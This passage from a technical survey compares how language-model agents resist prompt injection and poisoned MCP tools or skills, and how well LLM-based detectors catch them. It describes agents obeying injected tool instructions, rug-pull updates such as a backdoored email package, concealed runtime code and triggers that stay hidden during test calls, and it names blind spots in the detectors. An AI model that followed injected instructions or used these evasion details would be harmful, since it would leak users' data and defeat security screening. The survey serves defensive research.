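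Few experiments test the same model as both detector and agent on the same malicious tools. SafeMCP comes closest, but it has the weaknesses in scoring and choice of attacks described earlier. *MCP-ITP* (2026) measures attack success and detection on the same poisoned tools, but the detector and the agent may be different models. Without paired results, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from models failing to notice an attack and how much from noticing it and complying anyway.

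### How current models compare

Nearly all the models above date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, developers have trained their models specifically against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in text that a model reads. The injection is indirect when the text comes from a web page, a file or a tool instead of the user.

Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Late in 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Success rates against rival models reached 92%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Opus 5, released in 2026, attackers with 15 attempts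 succeeded only 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. None of the attacks on Opus 5's browser agent worked in 129 scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. But it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

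The clearest numbers for OpenAI come from the October update to its GPT-6 models. Cross reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones, the relevant kind for tools. If the second score meant that each attack had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

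Real attempts are not independent, however. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time, but the actual rate was 63%. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An average over many scenarios can therefore hide a few in which the agent is easy to attack, and a patient attacker will look for those.

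An attack's success depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

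In more general terms, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that constantly running automated attacks on its own models had significantly increased Gemini 2.5's protection against indirect prompt injections during tool use.

These results are evidence against the idea that capability itself makes a model vulnerable. Opus 5 is far more capable than Opus 4.5 but far harder to attack. *Weighing the Envelope*, published in November 2026, still repeats the MCPTox claim. The pattern probably belonged to a period when models followed instructions well but their developers had not yet taught them whose instructions to follow.

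The improvement may not extend to poisoned tool descriptions, because tests of indirect injection mostly place the attack in content that the agent retrieves. The two attacks differ enough that MCPTox found instructions written for returned text hardly work in descriptions.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies a system that lets web pages offer tools to an agent, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description, and their average success rates were 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models. For one of these attacks, the rate fell from 35% to 17%, and Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool. For another, Opus 4.6 called it in 50% of trials, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that exploited the way pages register their tools still succeeded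 94% to 100% of the time, so getting better at judging descriptions did little to prevent them.

The broadest recent measurement is *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), published in November. It covers 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 12 agent frameworks and 45 attack scenarios, with attacks in tool descriptions, input schemas and returned text. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases. In about two thirds of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. In 23% of the successes, the researchers also confirmed contact with the attacker's address, and in 12% they verified that a secret had left the machine. A code audit found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the 12 frameworks, so any resistance came mostly from the models.

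The newer results still measure whether an agent follows injected instructions, not whether it notices the attack. Reco, a security software vendor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 got nearly the same safety scores in very different ways. Opus 4.8 usually pointed out the injected instruction, explained why it was suspicious and declined. Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of all trials, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response stops the attack, but it could come from a separate filter as easily as from the model, and it gives the user no reason to remove the tool.

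## Do larger models and reasoning modes classify tools better?

In MCPTox, turning on a reasoning mode made the Qwen3 models carry out far more of the poisoned instructions. Extra ability might help a model that only judges tools more than it helps an agent, because the judge isn't trying to complete a task. Several 2026 studies swapped different language models into the same detector and compared the verdicts. Most tested agent skills, which contain far more text and code than a tool description.

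Some models make fewer mistakes of both kinds than others. More often, switching models reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, and neither price nor size reliably predicts which kind will increase.

### Three models in the same detectors

The broadest comparison is the one that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026. They tested six detectors, four from public skill hubs and two from independent developers. Two of the six use only fixed rules. The other four rely on a language model, but in different ways:

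- Cisco's skill-scanner puts the whole skill into one prompt.
- NVIDIA's skillspector has the model look for particular kinds of attack and then review the findings.
- Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard sends an agent through the files in three stages, the last of which filters out findings that seem wrong.
- skill-vetter is itself a skill, a written checklist that a coding agent follows as it reads the folder.

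The test set contained 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 1,147, but its tables add up to 1,477.) Two collections consist of wild skills, meaning skills found on a public hub. Researchers constructed the attacks in the other five.

Yang and colleagues checked the labels of the wild skills by hand, because collections differ in what they count as malicious. They asked whether each skill was designed to compromise its user and whether it could cause harm. They confirmed 95 of the 157 skills labeled malicious in one collection and 148 of 193 in the other. Of the unconfirmed skills, they dropped those that were merely risky or whose purpose was unclear, and kept the rest as harmless examples. They accepted the original labels for the constructed skills, and later found six that looked wrong.

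Each of the four detectors ran with three models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also open-weight, and GPT-5.4 is a commercial model from OpenAI. Each cell below gives the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the F1 score.

| Detector | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
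| skill-vetter | 93.0% / 6.3% / 0.943 | 92.4% / 7.1% / 0.938 | 94.6% / 30.8% / 0.879 |
| skill-scanner | 95.1% / 17.8% / 0.919 | 94.1% / 17.6% / 0.914 | 88.1% / 16.6% / 0.885 |
| skillspector | 68.7% / 7.0% / 0.793 | 85.8% / 10.3% / 0.890 | 94.2% / 22.2% / 0.902 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.5% / 13.6% / 0.891 | 79.8% / 7.3% / 0.864 | 86.1% / 8.5% / 0.898 |

The best result, an F1 of 0.943, came from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged nearly five times as many harmless ones. At market prices, a scan cost about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6 and about 51 cents with GPT-5.4, more than 400 times as much.

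The ranking of the three models depends on the detector. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 in skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard, and the lowest in the other two.

Whether skill-scanner used a language model made a larger difference than which model it used. It caught 36% of the malicious skills with rules alone and at least 88% with any of the three models.

### Where a model draws the line

A model's yes-or-no verdict depends on how suspicious the tool looks to it and on its decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which it answers "malicious". When the model gives only a verdict, nobody sets this threshold directly. It comes from the wording of the prompt and from how cautious the model became in training.

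Suppose that a model gives 20 tools the following suspicion scores, out of 100:

- **Malicious tools:** 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55, 45, 35, 20
- **Harmless tools:** 75, 50, 40, 30, 25, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5

It flags every tool whose score is at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Malicious tools flagged | Harmless tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.74 |
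| 35 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.82 |

The three rows apply different thresholds to the same scores, so the rise in F1 does not reflect a better model. F1 rises because half of the tools in this set are malicious, which makes missed attacks weigh heavily. If only one tool in ten were malicious and each row's two rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39, and the strictest threshold would look best.

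A model that is really better at the task separates malicious tools from harmless ones more cleanly. If the harmless tools that scored 75 and 50 had scored 20 instead, a threshold of 35 would still catch nine malicious tools but raise only one false alarm.

One fair way to compare models is to fix the false-positive rate and see which model detects more malicious tools. Another is to count how often a model scores a malicious tool higher than a harmless one. In the original example, this happens in 87 of the 100 possible pairs, regardless of the threshold. Both methods require the model to give each tool a score as well as a verdict.

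Most of the differences between models in Yang and colleagues' results look like shifts in the threshold for flagging a skill. In 11 of the 12 pairwise comparisons between models within the same detector, the model that caught more malicious skills also flagged more harmless ones. The exception is Qwen3.6 against DeepSeek-V4 in skill-vetter, where Qwen3.6 was better on both measures by less than one percentage point each.

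The pattern is clearest in skillspector. Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 detected 69%, 86% and 94% of malicious skills, but wrongly flagged 7%, 10% and 22% of benign ones. GPT-5.4 has the best F1 of the three partly because 60% of the test skills were malicious. If one skill in ten were malicious, the same rates would give Qwen3.6 an F1 of 0.59 and GPT-5.4 an F1 of 0.48.

The detectors' rules add to this effect. For example, skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding is rated "high" or "critical". Two models can flag the same suspicious line, but if one tends to rate such lines "medium", the skill gets through when that model does the scan.

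Asking the judge for its confidence makes the threshold adjustable. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tried this on 929 prompts for public-service chatbots in Singapore, 159 of them attacks. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The researchers combined the two into a score from 0 (safe, high confidence) to 1 (attack, high confidence).

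With the threshold in the middle of the confidence scale, GPT-5.1 caught 79% of the attacks and, going by its precision, flagged only 3 of the 770 harmless prompts. Gemini 3 Flash caught 92% and flagged 37. Picking the best threshold for each judge changed its F1 by less than 0.01, perhaps because the judges' stated confidence levels rarely indicated uncertainty.

### Where the models really differ

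A different threshold can't explain every result. In the largest gap in Yang and colleagues' data, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. Both scores are for the 129 wild skills from the collection where they confirmed 95 as malicious.

The published rates imply that with DeepSeek-V4 the detector flagged 9 of the 95 malicious skills and 9 of the 34 harmless ones. With Qwen3.6 it flagged 69 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. Moving a threshold probably wouldn't catch 60 more malicious skills with only one more false alarm. With DeepSeek-V4 the detector did worse than random on this collection, because it flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones.

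These skills are unusually hard to judge. All 34 harmless ones carried the label "malicious" until Yang and colleagues reviewed them, so they contain a lot of suspicious material. GPT-5.4 also did poorly on them in skill-vetter, where it flagged 63 of the malicious skills and 17 of the harmless ones, while Qwen3.6 flagged 83 and 8.

The gap between 0.16 and 0.79 could also come from the difference in model, the difference in reasoning mode, or both. DeepSeek-V4 ran with high reasoning effort, while Qwen3.6 ran with its reasoning mode off, only in this detector, because a single audit would otherwise have taken more than 1,000 seconds.

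Yang and colleagues also ran the Qwen3.6 detectors three times and found that AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills in this collection, while the simpler skill-scanner did so on 16%. AI-Infra-Guard's average F1 there was 0.73, so the 0.79 comes from one of its better runs. Overall F1 scores varied much less between runs because the changes in individual verdicts largely cancelled out.

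The prompt can change which model performs better. On 300 new skills from one benchmark, skill-vetter had an average F1 of 0.878 with Qwen3.6 and 0.784 with GPT-5.4. When Yang and colleagues added guidance about what does and doesn't count as an attack, Qwen3.6's score rose to 0.905 and GPT-5.4's to 0.950. GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 of the 150 harmless skills, and it missed fewer attacks. GPT-5.4 could evidently tell these skills apart, but the original checklist made it flag skills very readily.

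On another benchmark, which the researchers had not used in their error analysis, GPT-5.4 did best even with the original prompt. It missed about 52 of 154 malicious skills, compared with 109 for Qwen3.6. It raised more false alarms there too, but only on about 8 of 112 harmless skills.

### Do higher-tier judges do better?

Developers usually sell models in tiers, with larger and more expensive models at the top. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared five judges from different tiers of Anthropic's and Google's ranges.

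The system first lists what a skill claims to do and what its code and instructions actually do, using 29 predefined capabilities such as reading credentials or running shell commands. The judge receives this evidence and the skill, then answers "safe" or "malicious". A fixed rule overrides a "safe" verdict if the evidence contains something serious enough, such as code that downloads a file and then runs it. Because the rule applies to every judge, the results probably understate the differences between them.

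The test set had 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. The researchers generated 360 of the attacks with published methods, and the other 44 were real malicious skills from public registries.

| Judge | F1, all skills | Real malicious skills detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.949 | 28 of 44 (63.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.946 | 38 of 44 (86.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.940 | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
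| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.889 | 24 of 44 (54.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.882 | 27 of 44 (61.4%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest false-positive rate, at 7.4%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the lowest, at 2.2%. Some models were better classifiers overall. With the same false-positive rate, Opus caught 93% of the malicious skills and Gemini 3 Pro only about 82%, judging from its F1. Opus also missed fewer malicious skills than Gemini 2.5 Flash while raising fewer false alarms. But higher-tier models were not always better, since Gemini 3 Flash had a clearly higher F1 than the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro.

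The most surprising result is that Sonnet 4.5 detected ten more of the 44 real malicious skills than Opus 4.6, which is both the newer model and the higher tier. The 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates overlap slightly, running from about 73% to 94% for Sonnet and from about 49% to 76% for Opus.

Both judges saw the same skills, which allows a more sensitive test. If they were equally good, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance between 0.2% and 5% of the time, depending on how many skills they both missed. That would be fairly good evidence that Sonnet is better if this comparison had been planned in advance. But five judges make ten possible pairs, and this one was singled out after the results were known, which weakens the evidence.

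The comparison is also uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, at a setting where the answers vary, and the researchers later remeasured only Opus. Wu and colleagues could still retrieve only 56 of the 157 skills on the original list, and they removed 12 of those as possibly mislabelled, so the remaining 44 are not a random sample. They describe the ordering of the judges on these skills as weak evidence. The four judges other than Sonnet found between 24 and 28 of the 44, which is too narrow a range to rank them. Sonnet may well be better than the rest at spotting real attacks, but confirming this would take a few hundred such skills.

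Wang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MCPTox, make a second comparison in *MalSkills*. Their detector finds sensitive operations in a skill, such as reading a password file or sending data to a server, and builds a graph of how data moves between them. The graph helps with skills in which no single file looks malicious. For example, one file may copy a credential into a folder and another may upload the folder. The detector then assesses the graph using fixed patterns and a language model. The researchers tried five models on 100 malicious skills from past incidents on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones.

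| Model | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 92% | 5% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95% | 24% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78% | 15% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 14% | 0.76 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light and cheap model, caught more malicious skills than any other model but flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. It caught three more malicious skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and raised 19 more false alarms, which suggests that it has a lower threshold for flagging a skill. Wang, He and colleagues attribute most of the variation between the models to differences in this threshold.

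GPT-5.3-Codex caught far more malicious skills than DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same number of false alarms. It also caught more than Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with fewer false alarms. One possible reason is that the researchers developed their prompts with it, since it was the system's default model. Sonnet 4.6 came last, although an older Sonnet did very well in Wu and colleagues' system. With only 100 skills of each kind, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 70% and 92% is too large to be chance.

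### How small can the judge be?

Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. *PromptArmor* (2025) used three Qwen3 models to detect prompt injections. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, failed badly with reasoning on or off. The 8-billion-parameter model did much better, and the 32-billion-parameter model almost never missed an injection or raised a false alarm. In MCPTox, though, the same 32-billion-parameter model often obeyed poisoned tool descriptions when it worked as an agent.

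Skills are harder for small models to classify. In *SkillLite*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave whole skills to models that can run on a single graphics card and asked whether each skill was malicious. They used two large benchmarks, MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, and a set of skills found in the wild, of which 157 were labelled malicious and 299 harmless. The results below give the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

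| Model | MalSkillBench | Wild skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.4% / 0.4% | 3.8% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.6% / 0.7% | 3.8% / 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 47.9% / 1.4% | 5.7% / 0.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.7% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These models almost never raised a false alarm, but missed nearly every wild attack. Mixtral did worst, although it has the most parameters of the four. It is also by far the oldest, from 2023, so a model's age seems to matter more here than its size.

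The 157 wild skills come from the same list in which Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 as malicious, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. But Gemma detected only 6 of the 157, which would be a terrible score even if just 95 were malicious.

The models mainly had trouble finding the evidence. Ou and colleagues built a system, SkillLite, in which ordinary programs search the whole skill for sensitive operations, encoded text and attempts to bypass the user's approval. The language model reads SKILL.md to work out what the skill should need to do, then receives the findings with the surrounding code and decides whether they fit that purpose.

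With this help, Gemma's detection rate rose from 47% to 87% on MalSkillBench and from 4% to 74% on the wild skills. Its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.4% on MalSkillBench and 2.0% on the wild skills to about 5% on both. Its F1 on MalSkillBench was 0.905, close to skill-vetter's F1 with Qwen3.6 on a sample from the same benchmark.

Both kinds of help were necessary. On SkillTrustBench, SkillLite with Gemma caught 96% of the malicious skills, but only 33% without the search for evidence and 29% without the analysis of the skill's purpose. Given evidence that a skill reads passwords, but no analysis of whether the skill has a reason to, a small model mostly classifies the skill as harmless.

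Mixtral gained less. SkillLite raised its detection rate on MalSkillBench to only 31%, with a false-positive rate of 6%. Better evidence can make up for much, but not all, of a weaker model's lack of ability.

### Does reasoning help a judge?

Ou and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether reasoning helps detect malicious skills. They tested DeepSeek-R1 8B with reasoning on and off, giving it first the skill alone and then the skill with SkillLite's evidence. The results again list the detection rate first and the false-positive rate second.

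| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench, skill alone | 47.9% / 1.4% | 43.4% / 3.3% |
| SkillTrustBench, skill alone | 43.2% / 0.7% | 20.5% / 3.7% |
| Wild skills, skill alone | 5.7% / 0.0% | 9.6% / 2.0% |
| MalSkillBench, with evidence | 66.4% / 5.4% | 82.9% / 22.9% |
| SkillTrustBench, with evidence | 71.5% / 7.2% | 91.8% / 36.0% |
| Wild skills, with evidence | 63.7% / 7.4% | 82.2% / 24.4% |

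When the model had to find the evidence itself, reasoning improved both rates on the two large benchmarks and doubled the number of attacks caught on SkillTrustBench. On the wild skills, the model missed almost everything with or without reasoning.

When the model already had the evidence, reasoning made it more lenient. The share of malicious skills it caught fell by 17 to 20 percentage points, and the share of harmless skills it flagged fell by 17 to 29 points. A plausible explanation is that a list of suspicious findings makes the model lean towards answering "malicious", and reasoning lets it consider innocent explanations, some of which are wrong.

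F1 was slightly higher without reasoning in all three tests with evidence. But about half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious. If one in ten were malicious, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.62 with reasoning and 0.43 without it. Reasoning would therefore work better for screening a collection of mostly harmless skills, although it would miss more attacks and take about twice as long (22 seconds per skill instead of 12).

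This is one small model from a line built for reasoning, so turning reasoning off may have put it at an unusual disadvantage. Results for larger models come mostly from tests on prompts.

In March 2026, Le and colleagues reported that turning on reasoning mode, which they call "thinking", lowered F1 for every model they compared. They suggest that the instructions were already explicit, so more reasoning added complexity but no information.

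However, the "non-thinking" judges did reason, because the prompt made them classify the request, rate the possible harm and criticise their own draft verdict before giving a final answer. The experiment therefore shows that adding hidden reasoning to this written reasoning didn't help, not that a model should answer at once. With every model, the structured prompt gave a higher F1 than a prompt from OpenAI's guardrails software that asked for a direct verdict.

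The thinking was also brief, with a budget of 1,024 tokens (well under a thousand words) for the Gemini and Claude models and low effort for the GPT models. The researchers measured F1 at a fixed threshold, so thinking may have shifted the judges' thresholds without making them worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. A chatbot user's message is also much shorter and simpler to judge than a folder of code.

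Earlier studies of prompt injection found no consistent benefit either. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that explicit reasoning increased the cost of detection without reliably improving accuracy, though its test of model choice used only 100 samples. In *PromptArmor*, reasoning pushed the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from one extreme to the other, and it then missed 76% of the attacks. Reasoning made little difference to the 32-billion-parameter model, which already made almost no errors.

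*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested how reasoning affects the detection of unsafe content and invented facts at different thresholds. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it could lower the detection rate when only a very small share of false positives was allowed. This may be because models tend to assign near certainty to their conclusions after reasoning, even when they are wrong, so a strict threshold can't separate confident mistakes from correct warnings. For a detector that screens thousands of mostly harmless tools, performance at a very low false-positive rate matters more than average accuracy.

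No published test seems to compare how well a current frontier model detects malicious tools or skills at several levels of reasoning effort. Yang and colleagues ran each model at its default effort, except with one detector, where Qwen3.6 was too slow, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the model.

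## Which malicious tools does the screen miss, and why?

The best detector Yang and colleagues tested, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, still let through 62 of 884 malicious skills. A better model would catch some of these, but it would not help if the evidence is missing from the text it reads or if the tool behaves well until a particular moment. However, in most of the misses the researchers traced for detectors that use a language model, the detector had found the malicious behaviour and let the skill through anyway.

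### The evidence is not in the text

A tool's description can be accurate and still leave out something the code does. A judge that rejected every incomplete description would reject many honest tools, because honest developers leave things out too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that mismatches between descriptions and code are common, and that in 24.8% of them the tool had a side effect its description did not mention. Some tools have no description at all, because the Python software kit for MCP can generate descriptions from comments in the code and many developers never write those comments.

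The screen misses some attacks because the evidence in the package never reaches the model, or because the model is instructed not to report it. Yang and colleagues found 66 cases in which neither skill-scanner's rules nor its language model detected the attack. In 39 of them, the scanner had left the skill's instructions out of the prompt because they were too long. NVIDIA's skillspector divides the work between rules and a model, and its prompt instructs the model not to report the patterns assigned to the rules. If the rules fail to match an attack of that kind, neither part reports it.

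### The tool changes after approval

A real case came to light in September 2025. Someone had published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public site for JavaScript software, using the name of the email service Postmark without its involvement. Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding a backdoor. Koi reports that the early versions worked perfectly and that version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious behaviour from that version.

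According to Koi, nothing else changed, so a judge that reread the tool's description after the update would have found it unchanged. Only someone who compared the code of the two versions or watched where the emails went could have noticed the difference.

According to *ETDI*, applications typically do not fetch and check a tool's full definition again once the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that they do not alert the user when a definition changes.

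Changes are also very common, so they are harder to treat as a warning sign. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the server kept its identifiers while, for example, its description changed. The remote address of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name.

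Most of these changes are probably innocent, since developers often rewrite descriptions and switch hosting companies. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so the census could not count changes in what the tools do.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, measured behaviour directly by repeatedly sending the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the researchers had fixed their version numbers. The ProbeID system stores a trusted tool's responses and compares them with later ones, so it can detect a change in behaviour even when the tool's description stays the same. It cannot detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged, as secretly copying an email probably would.

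### Comparing what a tool declares with what it does

When the code is available, a detector can check it against the description. Wu and colleagues call this behavioural integrity verification, and it supplied the evidence for the five judges they compared. A real malicious skill for editing presentations shows how the method works:

1. **List the declared capabilities.** A program reads the structured fields in the skill's files, and a language model reads the prose description. The presentation skill declared that it would read project files, write files and list the contents of folders.
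2. **List the actual capabilities.** Separate programs analyse the code, and a language model reads the instructions. In one long script, the analysis found a line that decodes a scrambled string and runs the result as code. The decoded text gives an attacker remote control of the machine.
3. **Check the language model's claims.** The system discards any capability that the model reports without a matching quotation from the skill. This removes 5.7% of the model's claims.
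4. **Compare the lists.** If D is the set of declared capabilities and A the set of actual ones, the undeclared capabilities are those in A but not in D. Here they were decoding text and running code. The capabilities in D but not in A are ones that the skill claims and never uses.
5. **Look for dangerous combinations.** The analysis traces data through the code, for example from a stored password, through an encoding step, to the network. It also looks for known patterns such as downloading a file and then running it. The presentation skill matched the pattern for concealed code.
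6. **Decide.** While the judge gives its verdict, fixed rules turn the evidence into a risk rating. The system labels the skill malicious if the judge says so or if the rating is "high" or "critical".

The last step needs some judgement because a mismatch alone is weak evidence of malice. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. Of the mismatches their classifier labelled, it attributed only 18.9% to malice and most of the rest to causes such as poor documentation.

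The classifier labelled 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent's behaviour as malicious, but only 10% of undeclared file access. Nobody confirmed these estimates by running the skills.

Wu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the skills alone, without the comparison or the fixed rules, to see how much the method adds. The generated attacks came from two methods, Skill-Inject and SkillJect.

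| | Opus 4.6 alone | Opus 4.6 with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills detected | 14 of 44 | 28 of 44 |
| Skill-Inject attacks detected | 138 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| SkillJect attacks detected | 126 of 200 | 192 of 200 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 3 of 502 | 11 of 502 |

The full method caught twice as many real malicious skills but raised eight more false alarms. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evidence and how much from the fixed rules. Real attacks were much harder to detect than generated ones, and the method still missed 16 of the 44.

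The system can miss some malicious tools because of its design. It never runs the skill, so it can miss code that is assembled only when the skill runs. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it does not follow data from one file to another. It also records that a skill sends data over the network, but not the destination address.

That last gap would matter for a package like postmark-mcp. An email tool has to send data over the network, and sending a hidden copy of an email uses the same capability, so a comparison at this level would probably find no mismatch. The comparison isn't possible for a remote tool, because its code stays on someone else's server.

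### The tool is harmful only in certain situations

Some tools cannot be classified from their description, even in principle. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only when a later call meets hidden conditions.

The benchmark has 1,970 episodes, adapted from five existing collections of agent tasks. In each episode, the agent makes three test calls to request an ordinary response, check that the tool returns the right object, and run a consistency test. The defender then sees a proposed final call and must execute or reject it.

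The researchers paired malicious episodes with harmless ones that have the same task and outward interface. In one pair, the tool is a web search. The malicious call triggers the hidden behaviour by exporting the results with cross-checking and citations switched off, while the harmless call leaves both safeguards on and exports nothing.

A judge given only the tool's description would have to give both tools in a pair the same verdict. It could accept both and miss the attack, or reject both and raise a false alarm. Its detection rate would therefore about equal its false-positive rate, however capable the model was.

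The judges in the experiment had more to go on, because they saw a record of the test calls and the proposed final call. Those without training on such episodes still did very badly:

| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose judge, no training for the task | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, no training for the task | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Simple word-based classifier, trained | 90.9% | 17.7% |
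| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 95.4% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 95.8% | 5.0% |

The general-purpose judge accepted every call. GPT-5.4 rejected most calls of both kinds and could not tell them apart. The trained models used the researchers' method, VISTA-Guard, which counts the warnings and inconsistencies in the test calls and combines these counts with the settings of the final call.

Both the final call and the test calls were necessary. With the final call alone, the Llama model blocked 95.5% of malicious calls but also rejected 89.0% of harmless ones. With the test calls alone, it blocked 87.2% of malicious calls and rejected 41.1% of harmless ones.

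In one published example, a document-editing tool responded normally at first, but both later checks reported that its data did not match. The final call then exported a shared document with change tracking and confirmation turned off, though it also included reassuring settings, such as a safe mode. The untrained judge allowed the call, apparently because it weighed these details one by one without connecting the earlier mismatches to the export.

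The trained models' success may be partly due to how the researchers built the episodes. In one example, the harmless tool drops a connection during testing while the malicious one runs smoothly, and VISTA-Guard's built-in risk summary counts warnings as a sign of safety. Real attackers need not follow that pattern. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, the best of the trained models still blocked 97.6% of malicious calls, but it also rejected 25.5% of harmless ones.

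A judge with no special training can do better when it sees more test calls. In a separate test with 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 saw only the record of the test calls. After one or two calls, it accepted everything. After three, it blocked 56% of malicious actions and rejected 29% of harmless ones, and the scores for six calls imply about 89% and 27%. But this works only if the tool shows some sign of malice during testing. An attacker can choose a trigger that test calls are unlikely to set off, so passing the tests shows only that the tool was harmless under those conditions.

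### The judge finds the problem and lets it pass

Yang and colleagues read the detectors' reports and logs to find where each miss occurred. They counted an attack as identified only if a finding described the malicious behaviour itself, not an unrelated risk. Each skill could count up to three times per detector, once for each language model. The table leaves out a few skills that turned out to be mislabelled.

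| Detector | Attack not identified | Identified but rated too low | Identified but dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 66 | 119 | 0 |
| skillspector | 134 | 203 | 109 |
| skill-vetter | 16 | 0 | 151 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 47 | 28 | 324 |

In 934 of these 1,197 misses (78%), the detector had identified the attack. By contrast, detectors that used only fixed rules mostly failed to identify the attack. So adding a language model largely solves the problem of recognizing attacks, and many of the remaining errors come from deciding what to do about an attack once it is identified.

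Low ratings are hard to correct by raising them. One rule-based scanner detected that a skill was uploading customer data and reported undeclared network access, but rated it "medium", which was too low to block the skill. The same type of finding appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones, so blocking every skill that had it would also reject a large share of harmless skills.

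Dismissals are stranger, because the model often described the attack correctly. Skill-vetter's 151 dismissals fall into four groups:

- **No executable code (92).** The skill told the user or agent to do something harmful but did not itself contain code that did it.
- **A matter of quality (20).** The skill manipulated the agent's answers, for instance by favouring one vendor in evaluations. The model considered this dishonest but not a security problem.
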